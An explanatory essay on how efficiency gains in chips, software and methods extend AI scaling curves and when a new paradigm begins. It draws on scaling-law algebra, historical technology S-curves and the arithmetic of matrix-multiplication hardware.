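# Efficiency gains and new paradigms in AI: when faster chips, software and networks extend an existing curve, and when a new one begins

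## What it means to improve a technology or to replace it

The AI systems behind today's chatbots are mathematical models. They are trained through a long run of arithmetic on specialised chips, which adjusts the model to fit a large body of examples. Engineers have improved these systems by getting more arithmetic for the same money, through faster chips, better low-level software and faster links between machines. Researchers have also improved them by changing the kind of model or the way it learns. Many forecasters think a faster chip lets the same kind of model go further along the curve that relates its performance to the effort put into it, while a new kind of model or training starts another curve with its own slope and limit. If they are right, cheaper computing can do little to improve a model whose curve is near its limit, and the record of one curve is a poor guide to the next.

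In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes "shifting the curve" from "shifting the paradigm". The curve shifts when developers tweak a model's design, run it more efficiently, or use a new generation of hardware. Suppose a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and one that solves 60% costs $100 million. An improvement that doubles efficiency would cut those costs to $5 million and $50 million. The paradigm shifts less often, when developers change what they scale up or add a new kind of scaling. Amodei's example is the reinforcement learning that companies took up in 2024, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones.

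Amodei placed DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the expected trend of falling costs because its clever engineering got more out of ordinary pretraining (training on large amounts of text). DeepSeek's R1 added the reinforcement-learning stage to V3, which put it on the new curve, although Amodei thought it much less interesting than V3 as engineering. Developers had spent so little on that stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

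Amodei writes of shifting a curve, while other writers describe models as moving along one. The two descriptions are consistent but use different horizontal axes. When performance is plotted against dollars, a chip that does twice the arithmetic per dollar shifts the whole curve to the left. On a plot of performance against the amount of arithmetic, the same chip leaves the curve in place, but a given budget reaches a point further to the right.

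### S-curves and paradigms

The idea that technologies improve along a curve is older than language models. The management consultant Richard Foster popularised it in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, which has a chapter presenting the S-curve as a new forecasting tool. On an S-curve, early work on a technology yields little because engineers are still learning what fails. Performance then climbs quickly until it nears some physical or architectural limit, where further effort yields smaller and smaller gains.

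A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example from industrial chemistry. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms devoted about 100 man-years to improving ways to make phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of plastics, from naphthalene, and performance rose steadily. Another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 brought only limited progress. A rival process used orthoxylene, which cost 20% more than naphthalene until the early 1960s. It caught up when advances in oil refining made orthoxylene more plentiful. When the new process caught up therefore depended on the price of an input as well as on the flattening of the old curve.

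The horizontal axis in that example is effort, in man-years. A plot against calendar time can look quite different, since a technology may seem to improve faster only because more people are working on it. A second family of S-curves tracks how many people have adopted a technology and does not directly show how well it performs. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) argues that the usual error with adoption curves is misinterpreting them, and warns that it is easy to be overconfident when fitting curves to technologies in their formative phase. The same warning applies to performance curves.

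Foster's scheme leaves much to the user's judgment. MIT's class reading guide *The Evolution of Markets and Patterns of Technology Changes* includes two questions on the chapter that are hard to answer for AI: what determines the limits of an S-curve, and what should go on its vertical axis?

Four years before Foster's book, the economist Giovanni Dosi made a similar distinction in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it for the shared framework within which scientists do their normal work. A technological paradigm consists of a model of the thing to be made and the problems that model poses. For the microprocessor, these are the basic design of the device and continuing tasks such as increasing its computing capacity and making it smaller. Steady work on these tasks produces what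 Dosi calls a trajectory. He links continuous change to progress along a trajectory and discontinuous change to the appearance of a new paradigm.

In language modelling, the dominant paradigm is the Transformer, a neural network architecture from 2017, together with the practice of training it to predict text. Engineers working within it share the problems of keeping chips busy, preventing large training runs from becoming unstable, and getting a lower error from the same budget. A current Transformer differs from the 2017 original in several of its internal parts. Neither Foster nor Dosi specifies how many such replacements make a different technology, a question that an equation helps answer.

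### Training and the scaling law

A neural network is a long chain of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear steps in between. The entries of the matrices are its parameters, and they start out random. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, so the loss is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was close to 0. For each batch of text, the training program calculates which way to adjust every parameter to lower the average loss, then makes those small adjustments.

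Almost all of this is multiplication and addition. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the nudges takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers call this total compute and write it as C.

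Across runs of many sizes, loss falls with compute in a regular way that a short formula, called a scaling law, captures well:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the error that no amount of compute removes. It exists because text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would often miss the next word. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

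In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to small Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, trained on web text. They obtained E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. With those values, 10¹⁶ FLOP leaves a reducible loss of 2.80 and a total loss of 4.70, which means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.9%, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.093), or 0.94, which cuts it by about 6%, to 2.63. Ten times the compute cuts it by 19%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times the compute, and halving it twice takes some three million times.

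Returns diminish from the first operation onward, so the curve has no slow start, and the flattening that Foster described as a late stage is present throughout. An S shape does appear when the vertical axis is a percentage score on a test, partly because scores cannot go below 0 or above 100.

An exponent depends on the whole experimental set-up, not just the architecture. In the 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got an exponent of 0.154 from Transformers trained on different text, split into tokens in a different way. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute instead of 1,700. A comparison between two architectures is therefore of little use unless the same team trained both on the same data and tuned them with equal care.

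### What goes into effective compute

The C in the scaling law has to come from somewhere. For a training run, an accounting identity lays out the sources:

effective compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time × gains from methods

Multiplying the first four factors gives physical compute, the number of FLOP the chips actually perform. Peak rate is the number of operations per second a chip could perform without delays. Utilisation is the share of that rate a real workload achieves. The last factor converts physical compute into the amount an older method would have needed for the same result.

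| Factor | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Bigger budgets, cheaper chips, networks that let more chips share one job |
| Peak rate per chip | Faster chips |
| Utilisation | Better kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip), networks that leave chips waiting less |
| Time | Longer runs, fewer interruptions |
| Gains from methods | Better optimisers, model components, data, and choices of model size |

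A hypothetical training run uses 1,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 30 days at 40% utilisation, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOP of physical compute. If engineers write better kernels and raise utilisation to 50%, the same chips deliver 1.25 times as much compute in the same period, and with α = 0.093 the reducible loss falls by about 2%. Perfect utilisation, which no real workload attains, would deliver 2.5 times as much compute and cut the reducible loss by 8% compared with the original 40%, and this is the most that raising utilisation could achieve.

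Some gains are easy to misclassify. FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a Transformer relates each token to the others, is an algorithm, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that it saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. In the identity, it therefore raises utilisation and does not change the last factor.

The physical factors all act through compute, which enters the scaling law as a single number. An extra FLOP therefore has the same effect whether it comes from a new chip, a better kernel or a longer run. None of these can directly change E, A or α. A new chip may make another architecture practical to train, but the constants then change because of the architecture. Changes of method can alter all three constants, and a single multiplying factor may not describe their effect correctly.

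### The compute multiplier

The usual measure of a better method is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old one. Amodei estimates that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. Because some methods' advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function f(C) of the old method's compute C. The new method reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C).

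The form of f follows from the scaling laws of the two methods. Let the old method have constants A and α, let the new one have A′ and α′, and let both have the same floor E. They reach the same loss when

A · C^(−α) = A′ · C′^(−α′)

where C′ is the compute that the new method uses. Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (A′/A)^(1/α′) · C^(α/α′)

and dividing C by this gives the multiplier:

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

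When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant, so the gain is scale-invariant. A method with a multiplier of 2 halves the compute needed for a given loss, both in a student project and in the largest training run. With α = 0.093, a multiplier of 2 requires an A′ only 6% smaller than A, which is the earlier doubling example in reverse. On a graph of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, the two methods appear as parallel straight lines.

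When α′ is larger than α, the lines diverge and the multiplier f grows as C^(1 − α/α′). Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, the leading language-modelling architecture before the Transformer, and 0.093 for the Transformer, which makes the power about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute then raises the multiplier about 1.9 times. A multiplier of 2 at one budget becomes roughly 26 at a budget ten thousand times larger and 0.15 at one ten thousand times smaller. At the smallest budget the new method would look clearly worse than the old one, and a researcher who could run only small experiments might well drop it.

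A multiplier of this kind grows as budgets grow, even in years when nobody invents anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) counts many past improvements in pretraining as scale-dependent in this sense, and treats their influence as weak evidence against extrapolating from past algorithmic progress.

The derivation assumes that both methods have the same floor. If the new method has a lower one, E′, it reaches the old floor E with a finite amount of compute, while the old method only approaches E however much compute it uses. The multiplier then grows without limit as the loss approaches E, and it is undefined below E because the old method cannot reach those losses. Whether this can happen between two language models depends on what E represents. Gundlach and colleagues take it to be the inherent unpredictability of the text, which varies with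 the dataset but should be the same for every model, and they use a value of 1.9 throughout. A method can still stall above that level. For example, a model that is given only the last three words cannot use a clue from the previous page, whatever its size.

### A working yardstick

These formulas suggest a way of sorting improvements. A refinement multiplies effective compute by a bounded factor and leaves the shape of the curve as it was. Faster chips, better kernels, better networks and scale-invariant changes of method all belong here. An improvement is a candidate for a new curve if it does at least one of the following:

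1. It changes the scaling exponent, so that its advantage keeps growing with compute.
2. It lowers the floor, so that it reaches results the old method could not reach at any price.
3. It makes performance respond to a new input, one that previously bought little.

The third case is separate because the scaling law above has only one input, training compute. Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, also improve with the compute they spend on answering. According to Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, some models now keep improving with such compute far beyond the most they used per task in training. A formula for their performance needs a second variable, because no single value of the old multiplier can account for every amount of answer-time compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the split between reasoning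 models and others is not perfectly clean, because developers scaled up answer-time compute, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and had models produce reasoning tokens, all within the same few months.

This yardstick is provisional and can mislead. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published advice on dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the advice gave too little to text. Gundlach and colleagues derived the multiplier for switching from the old recipe to the new. It is close to 1 around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², and at very large budgets it grows roughly as the square root of compute. By the first test, the switch is a candidate for a new curve, but the architecture, the training objective and the engineers' list of problems stayed the same. Dosi would probably not have called it a new paradigm.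 The switch corrected a mistake whose effect grew with scale, which is why a changed exponent makes an improvement only a candidate for a new curve.

The bound on a refinement also applies to only one refinement at a time. If their effects multiply fully, ten refinements that each give a 1.2-fold gain produce about a 6-fold gain together, and the algebra sets no limit on how many more engineers can find. Over a few years, a steady supply of refinements could carry a technology further than a new curve would. The yardstick classifies individual improvements, but how long the supply lasts is an empirical question.

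The choice of vertical axis also matters. Loss is convenient because it falls smoothly, but people use these models to write programs and answer questions, and performance on those tasks can improve at a different rate from loss. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning and better data might raise performance on practical tasks much more than they lower loss. Such a change could look minor by the first two tests and still matter a great deal to users.

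*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that replacing loss with another measure creates its own problems. A model whose chance of outscoring someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% to 88% has taken two equal steps on one common statistical scale, but it has not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. Prediction loss is no better as a measure of ability, since it relates to capability roughly as reaction time relates to human intelligence. Of the three tests, the one for a new input is least affected by this problem because it requires only evidence that performance improved when developers supplied more of something. The tests for exponent and floor depend on the scale, and they are most reliable when both methods use the same data and the same measure of loss.

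## What earlier technologies show about limits and successors

Some older technologies have long enough records to show how far engineers can get with refinements alone. One of the best documented is optical lithography, which chipmakers use to print circuits. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist, and a machine called an aligner projects the image of a patterned mask onto the wafer. The main measure of an aligner is the smallest feature it can print, because smaller circuits run faster and cooler.

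### Optical lithography

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, collected the research costs and sales of every commercial aligner project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry. The record appears to fit Foster's S-curve. Aligners of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). By the early 1990s they cost two or three million dollars and printed lines well under a micron, and progress had become slower and more expensive.

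From 1977 onwards, industry experts confidently predicted that the technology was about to reach its limit. They relied on a standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens), and k₁ is a number that depends on the lens and the resist. The experts took k₁ to be about 1 and the largest usable NA to be about 0.167. With the usual light source, at a wavelength of 0.436 microns, the smallest feature was 2.6 microns. Even the shortest wavelengths they thought practical gave a limit of about 1.4 microns.

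A bigger lens seemed to be no help, because it reduces the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 · λ / NA²

Chipmakers wanted this depth to be at least three times the smallest feature, to leave themselves a margin of error. Putting the two formulas together gives

0.5 · λ / NA² ≥ 3 · k₁ · λ / NA, so NA ≤ 0.5 / (3 · k₁)

which is 0.167 when k₁ is 1. The wavelength cancels, so a different lamp would not have made a bigger lens usable. Shorter wavelengths looked like the only way forward, and X-rays and electron beams have far shorter ones than light. The experts expected one or the other to take over within the decade.

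The experts used the correct formulas but put in values based on the practice of the day. Until 1980 most aligners focused light with mirrors, and it is very hard to build a mirror system with an aperture above 0.167. Glass lenses can have larger apertures, and Nikon and Canon, which entered the industry in the early 1980s with long experience in optics, made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the old 0.436-micron light, an aperture of 0.5 and a k₁ of 0.8 give a smallest feature of 0.7 microns, half the supposed limit.

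By 1994 experts had moved the limit to 0.2 microns and again expected a replacement within a few years. Griff Resor describes a later roadmap that gave optical lithography six more years, but the industry soon dropped it as manufacturers got more out of wavelengths of 0.248 and 0.193 microns. According to the trade site SemiWiki, optical methods later produced the chip generation labelled 14 nanometres, or 0.014 microns, although by then such labels no longer matched the size of any particular feature. A successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography, reached volume production around 2019, about four decades after the first predictions.

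The rivals that experts had originally backed did worse, despite their better resolution. Fabian Pease recounts that electron beams drew lines under 0.1 microns wide in 1960, and that companies spent many millions of dollars trying to turn them and X-rays into production tools. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But a beam narrow enough for fine lines writes slowly, and X-ray machines needed costly sources and fragile masks. The required feature size also kept shrinking. The first X-ray aligners aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. Pease concludes that a newcomer must be ten times better than an established technology to displace it.

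Henderson concludes that the S-curve is more useful for predicting where firms will invest than for predicting physical limits. People in the industry had worked with the same lenses and tolerances for so long that they mistook current performance for a physical limit.

### The airspeed record

A predicted limit proved much more accurate in aviation. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Henderson cites the historian Edward Constant's account of how engineers used basic physics to foresee the limits of piston-engined aircraft. Jets then took the official speed record.

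| Year | Aircraft | Propulsion | Record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 469 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 606 |
| 1955 | North American F-100C | Turbojet | 822 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,132 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet working partly as a ramjet | 2,193 |

In 2017 a heavily modified P-51 fighter set a piston-engine record of 531 mph in level flight, only 13% faster than the Messerschmitt had flown 78 years earlier. Speeds rose so little partly because air forces had moved their money to jets. But no plausible amount of tuning would have brought a propeller aircraft close to the SR-71's speed.

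The switch from piston engines to jets is hard to see in the airspeed record. The official record rose by about 21 mph a year between 1939 and 1945, although wartime secrecy hid some faster flights. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* looked for single records that represented more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found only one, set by the Fairey Delta 2, which represented 19 years. Average growth rose from 16 mph a year before that flight to 129 mph a year after it. But the previous record holder was also a jet, so anyone who dated the new curve from this jump would have placed its start a decade late.

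No crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has beaten the 1976 speed record. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes three or four generations of technology, each improved until it reached its limits. He calls the last generation ramjets, engines that use the aircraft's own speed to compress incoming air, and thinks nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to build the next one. Faster flight was physically possible. In 2004, NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic as the fuel burns. The crewed record still stands because nobody has built a crewed aircraft that uses this technology.

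### Disk drives and irregular steps

Speed and feature size are convenient measures because buyers wanted faster chips with smaller features for decades. Buyers of disk drives, which Clayton Christensen studied, did not all want the same thing. A disk drive stores data on spinning magnetic platters, which a small head reads and writes. Engineers can improve a component, such as the head, or change the architecture, which is the way the parts fit together. Drive makers changed the architecture when they moved from 14-inch platters to 8-inch and then 5.25-inch ones.

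Christensen studied the technological history of the whole disk-drive industry, where individual components often improved well after a firm might have written them off. Henderson reports that he thought a predicted limit could be self-fulfilling, because a firm that believed the prediction moved its engineers to the alternative. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that new entrants had an advantage over established firms in architectural innovation but not in component innovation. Smaller drives, an architectural innovation, at first held too little data for mainframe makers but suited the makers of smaller computers. On a plot of capacity, they would have looked like a failed successor. Christensen therefore considered the usual diagram, in which one S-curve crosses another, misleading for architectural changes.

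Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve more broadly in 2005, using performance data on 14 technologies in four industries, including computer printers and monitors. They defined each technology by the scientific principle it used, so that nobody could later call an improvement a new technology just because it was fast. Few of the paths looked like a single S. More often, performance stood still for years, jumped, and stood still again. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never crossed, whereas in the textbook picture the new technology starts lower, crosses the old one once and stays ahead.

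The two then joined other researchers to build this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compares it with eight other models, including Moore's law. If performance commonly stays flat between steps, a flat stretch is poor evidence that a technology has reached its limit, because no one can tell from the performance data alone whether another step is coming.

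### The sailing ship effect

Some scholars think competition from a new technology can set off a late burst of improvement in the old one, which they call the sailing ship effect. Rickard's *The Sailing Ship Effect* repeats the popular claim that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship arrived than in the 300 years before. If the effect is real, the two technologies' curves depend on each other, and forecasters could treat a burst of progress in an old technology as a possible sign that its replacement is close.

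*The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* defines the effect as improvement that people seek intentionally because a competing technology is emerging, so a historian has to show that motive, not only that the old technology improved as the new one emerged. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly exemplary cases and found the effect in neither. Howells suspected that superficial knowledge of such histories had misled earlier writers and that the effect, if it occurs, is rare.

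Later studies disagree about the original case. In *The "sailing ship effect"*, Mendonça (2013) used quantitative evidence and a review of maritime history to argue that merchant sailing ships modernised before steamships became effective competitors, which would rule out a defensive response. In *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) reached the opposite conclusion from a new statistical analysis of sail against steam.

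Mendonça's later work complicates the dispute. In *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, Damásio and Mendonça (2022) tested whether growth in the average tonnage of British sailing ships from 1865 to 1914 helped to predict growth in the average tonnage of steamships a year later, and vice versa. Using a standard linear model, they found no link in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and fitted a model that allowed for non-linear links. In that model, steamship growth helped to predict sailing ship growth the following year, but only steamships' own past growth helped to predict steamship growth.

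These results give modest support for the effect. The estimated influence of steam's past on sail was 5.5, with a standard error of 2.0, and that of sail's own past was 4.7, with a standard error of 2.6. Only the first is statistically significant by the usual test, but the two estimates are too close to show that sail had lost all momentum of its own. Average tonnage is also an ambiguous measure. It rises when owners scrap small sailing ships that steam has made unprofitable, even if nobody has designed a better one, and both kinds of ship gained from new hull materials. The statistics also don't show what shipbuilders intended.

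### One curve or many

Steamships replaced sailing ships, but a merchant who cared only about the cost of moving cargo could have drawn both on a single curve. The progress described by Moore's law can likewise be seen as one curve or as a succession of technologies. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later changed the interval to two years. The count followed a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale for decades.

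The techniques behind that line changed repeatedly. Early aligners held the mask against the wafer or just above it. Mirror-based projection scanners came next and won most of the market within four years of their launch, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*. The scanners needed more accurate masks, so mask makers switched from cameras to electron-beam systems. Electron beams, which never replaced optical lithography on the production line, helped to prolong its use.

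Machines with glass lenses followed the scanners. Henderson counts them among the refinements that moved the limit of optical lithography. For companies that built aligners, though, they were a new architecture, and Henderson and Kim Clark had earlier used this industry to explain why such changes bring down established firms. Both descriptions are correct, because one concerns how circuits are printed and the other how the machine is designed.

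Technologies nest inside one another in this way, and a new paradigm at one level often looks like a refinement one level up. Around 2011, chipmakers began to replace flat transistors with ones whose conducting channel stands up like a fin. Transistor engineers had to work with a new structure and its new problems, while computer designers got a faster, lower-power chip that ran the same programs. In the accounting identity for effective compute, that chip has a higher peak rate. This pattern does not hold when the new component lets designers build something that was previously impractical, as cheap small disk drives did for portable computers.

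The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the idea of nested curves to computing as a whole. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plots calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century, through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, that pressure to find a new one builds as the old one flattens, and that together they produce at least exponential growth. He expected three-dimensional computing to replace the flat integrated circuit.

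This claim depends on the size and timing of each replacement, which entirely determine the long-run growth rate. Suppose every paradigm raises the ceiling on performance tenfold and a new one takes over every ten years. Performance then grows by an average of 26% a year. If the gap lengthens to twenty years, the average falls to 12%, and if no successor arrives, growth eventually stops. A smooth historical plot includes only the successors that arrived.

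Kurzweil's reason to expect more new paradigms is that people use each generation of computers to design the next. Faster aircraft didn't help aircraft designers in a comparable way. But the airspeed record also stalled because no customer would pay for a faster aircraft, and better design tools don't remove that obstacle. A new paradigm needs both a workable idea and someone willing to fund it through the years when it performs worse than the old one.

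### Applying these histories to AI

In 1977, lithography experts treated k₁ as a constant, although it reflected the state of a whole production process. The 1.4-micron limit failed because the numbers in the formula went out of date, even though the formula still held. The exponent in a scaling law likewise reflects a whole experimental set-up, so a limit calculated from today's exponent could fail in the same way.

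AI forecasters also have less evidence and theory to work from than lithographers or aircraft designers had. Well-tested physics explains the Rayleigh criterion and the behaviour of air near the speed of sound, whereas a scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs, and no generally accepted theory predicts where it must bend. There is no agreed measure of general AI capability comparable to microns for chip features or miles per hour for aircraft.

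These histories cannot show how likely AI is to find a successor when its present methods reach their limits, because industries that stall tend to attract fewer studies. The disk drive, chip and printer industries were all thriving when scholars chose to study them. Suppose 20 technologies reach their limits and 8 of them have successors. If historians write about all 8 but only 2 of the other 12, a reader will see successors in 8 cases out of 10 when the true rate is 4 in 10.

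A second bias is that failed predictions of limits are more likely to be studied than correct ones. Henderson studied lithography because it had outlived so many forecasts of its end, and correct forecasts, such as the one about propellers, make less surprising case studies. An unbiased estimate of how often such forecasts are right would need a list of technologies and their predicted limits made before anyone knew the outcomes, including technologies that were later abandoned.

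## Engineering analysis: faster chips for matrix multiplication

The rate at which a chip multiplies matrices is AI's nearest counterpart to the smallest feature an aligner can print. A Transformer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer multiplies that list by several matrices of parameters, or weights. If the list has 8,192 numbers, multiplying it by a square matrix of the same width produces 8,192 outputs. Each output takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 134 million operations. Steps that handle each number separately, such as rescaling the list, take a few operations per number, or tens of thousands in total.

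*Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) breaks down the arithmetic and running time of training one layer of BERT, an early Transformer. Matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, because the other steps, which needed little arithmetic, still had to move a lot of data. Even an infinitely fast matrix unit would have made that layer only about 2.6 times faster.

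### How a matrix unit works

A processor that did these operations one at a time would waste most of its energy. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, says that on an old chip process, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs uses about 20 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition themselves. NVIDIA's tensor cores multiply two small matrices with a single instruction, which cuts the overhead to 22% of the energy used for arithmetic, according to Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

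Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) use a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply and add. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a grid 128 cells wide and 128 high, which works as follows:

1. The chip copies a block of 128 × 128 weights from its main memory and puts one weight in each cell.
2. It feeds in rows of inputs, staggered so that each input reaches a cell together with the partial sum it belongs to.
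3. Each cell multiplies its weight by the input, adds the result to the sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.
4. Finished sums leave at the bottom of the grid while the next rows are still entering.

Once the grid is full, all 16,384 cells work in every clock cycle, but the chip supplies only 128 new inputs per cycle. Each input is multiplied by 128 weights as it crosses the grid, each weight stays in place for many rows of inputs, and no partial sum goes to memory. Google's newer grids are 256 cells wide, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. They do four times as much arithmetic per cycle with twice as many inputs, although a matrix narrower than the grid leaves some cells idle.

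### The roofline bound

A matrix unit can work only on numbers that have reached it. Suppose a task needs W operations and moves Q bytes between main memory and the processor. With a peak rate P and a memory bandwidth M, the arithmetic takes at least W/P seconds and the movement at least Q/M. A chip can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the total time:

T = max(W/P, Q/M)

Dividing W by T gives the highest rate the task can attain:

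attainable rate = min(P, M × W/Q)

W/Q is the number of operations per byte moved. The bound is called the roofline because a graph of attainable rate against W/Q rises and then goes flat at P.

NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision and a bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. It therefore needs about 295 operations per byte to run at full speed. To multiply a B × D matrix of inputs by a D × F matrix of weights, it does 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number it moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, so

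operations per byte = BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

With D and F both 8,192, the result depends on how many tokens, B, the chip handles at once.

| | 8,192 tokens at once | One token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Bytes moved | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 1 |
| Time for arithmetic | 1,112 microseconds | 0.14 microseconds |
| Time for movement | 120 microseconds | 40 microseconds |

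Training resembles the first case because the whole text is available from the start. A faster matrix unit shortens training almost in proportion to its speed, until the arithmetic takes no longer than moving the data. A chatbot writing a reply to one person is in the second case because each new token depends on the one before. The chip must read every weight to produce a single token, and the matrix unit is idle more than 99% of the time. The time per token would therefore halve if M doubled but stay the same if P doubled.

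Companies get round this by generating tokens for many users together. When B is small compared with D and F, the formula reduces to roughly B, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens in a batch to keep its matrix unit busy. Batching lets many tokens share each read of the weights, but it does not make any one reply faster. For a model with 200 billion 16-bit parameters on 32 of Google's older TPU v4 chips, reading the weights takes about 10 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about 100 tokens a second if the model produces one per pass. Batching also does little for attention, the step that relates a token to earlier ones, because the chips must read a separate stored record for each conversation.

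### Where the speed came from

Dally reports a roughly 5,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2024 in how fast a single NVIDIA chip runs trained models, and attributes it to five sources.

| Source of speed | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 3× |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× |
| Larger chips | 2× |

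These factors multiply to 4,800. This total overstates the newer chip's advantage, because a 4-bit operation does less than the 32-bit operation of 2012, and the chip can skip zeros only if a model's weights contain them in a regular pattern. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, which implies that the newer chip draws about four times as much power.

Shrinking transistors used to bring larger gains because engineers could lower the voltage each time, so a given area of chip held more transistors but drew the same power at the same frequency. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, according to slides by the Google chip designer Norm Jouppi. Denser chips have run hotter since then.

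*Defying Moore*, an analysis in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what shrinking alone still offers. Going from the chip generation labelled 12 nanometres to the one labelled 3 nanometres spans three generations, and the conventional expectation of a doubling each time gives 8×. The analysis divides a program's running time into shares limited by computation (r_c), memory bandwidth (r_b) and delays (r_l), and gives each its own speedup s:

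overall speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

About 6.7 times as much computing circuitry fits on the chip and runs about 2.2 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. The model sets s_b to 1, since designers can attach equally fast memory to an old chip. For language models it takes shares of 64%, 26% and 10%. If delays shrink with the square root of the added area, the formula gives

1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

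Because the memory term accounts for three-quarters of the denominator, even an infinitely large s_c would raise the answer only to about 3.3. For typical workloads across MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks, the gain is 2.1×. Going from 7 to 3 nanometres yields only 1.45×, even for language models.

The model's predictions for two existing chips, NVIDIA's V100 and A100, were mostly somewhat too high. For BERT, the predicted speedup was 2.3× and the measured speedup was 2.1×. The 2.9× figure therefore looks high for the stated workload, but it depends heavily on the memory share. A program limited purely by computation would get the full 14.5×, well above the conventional 8×.

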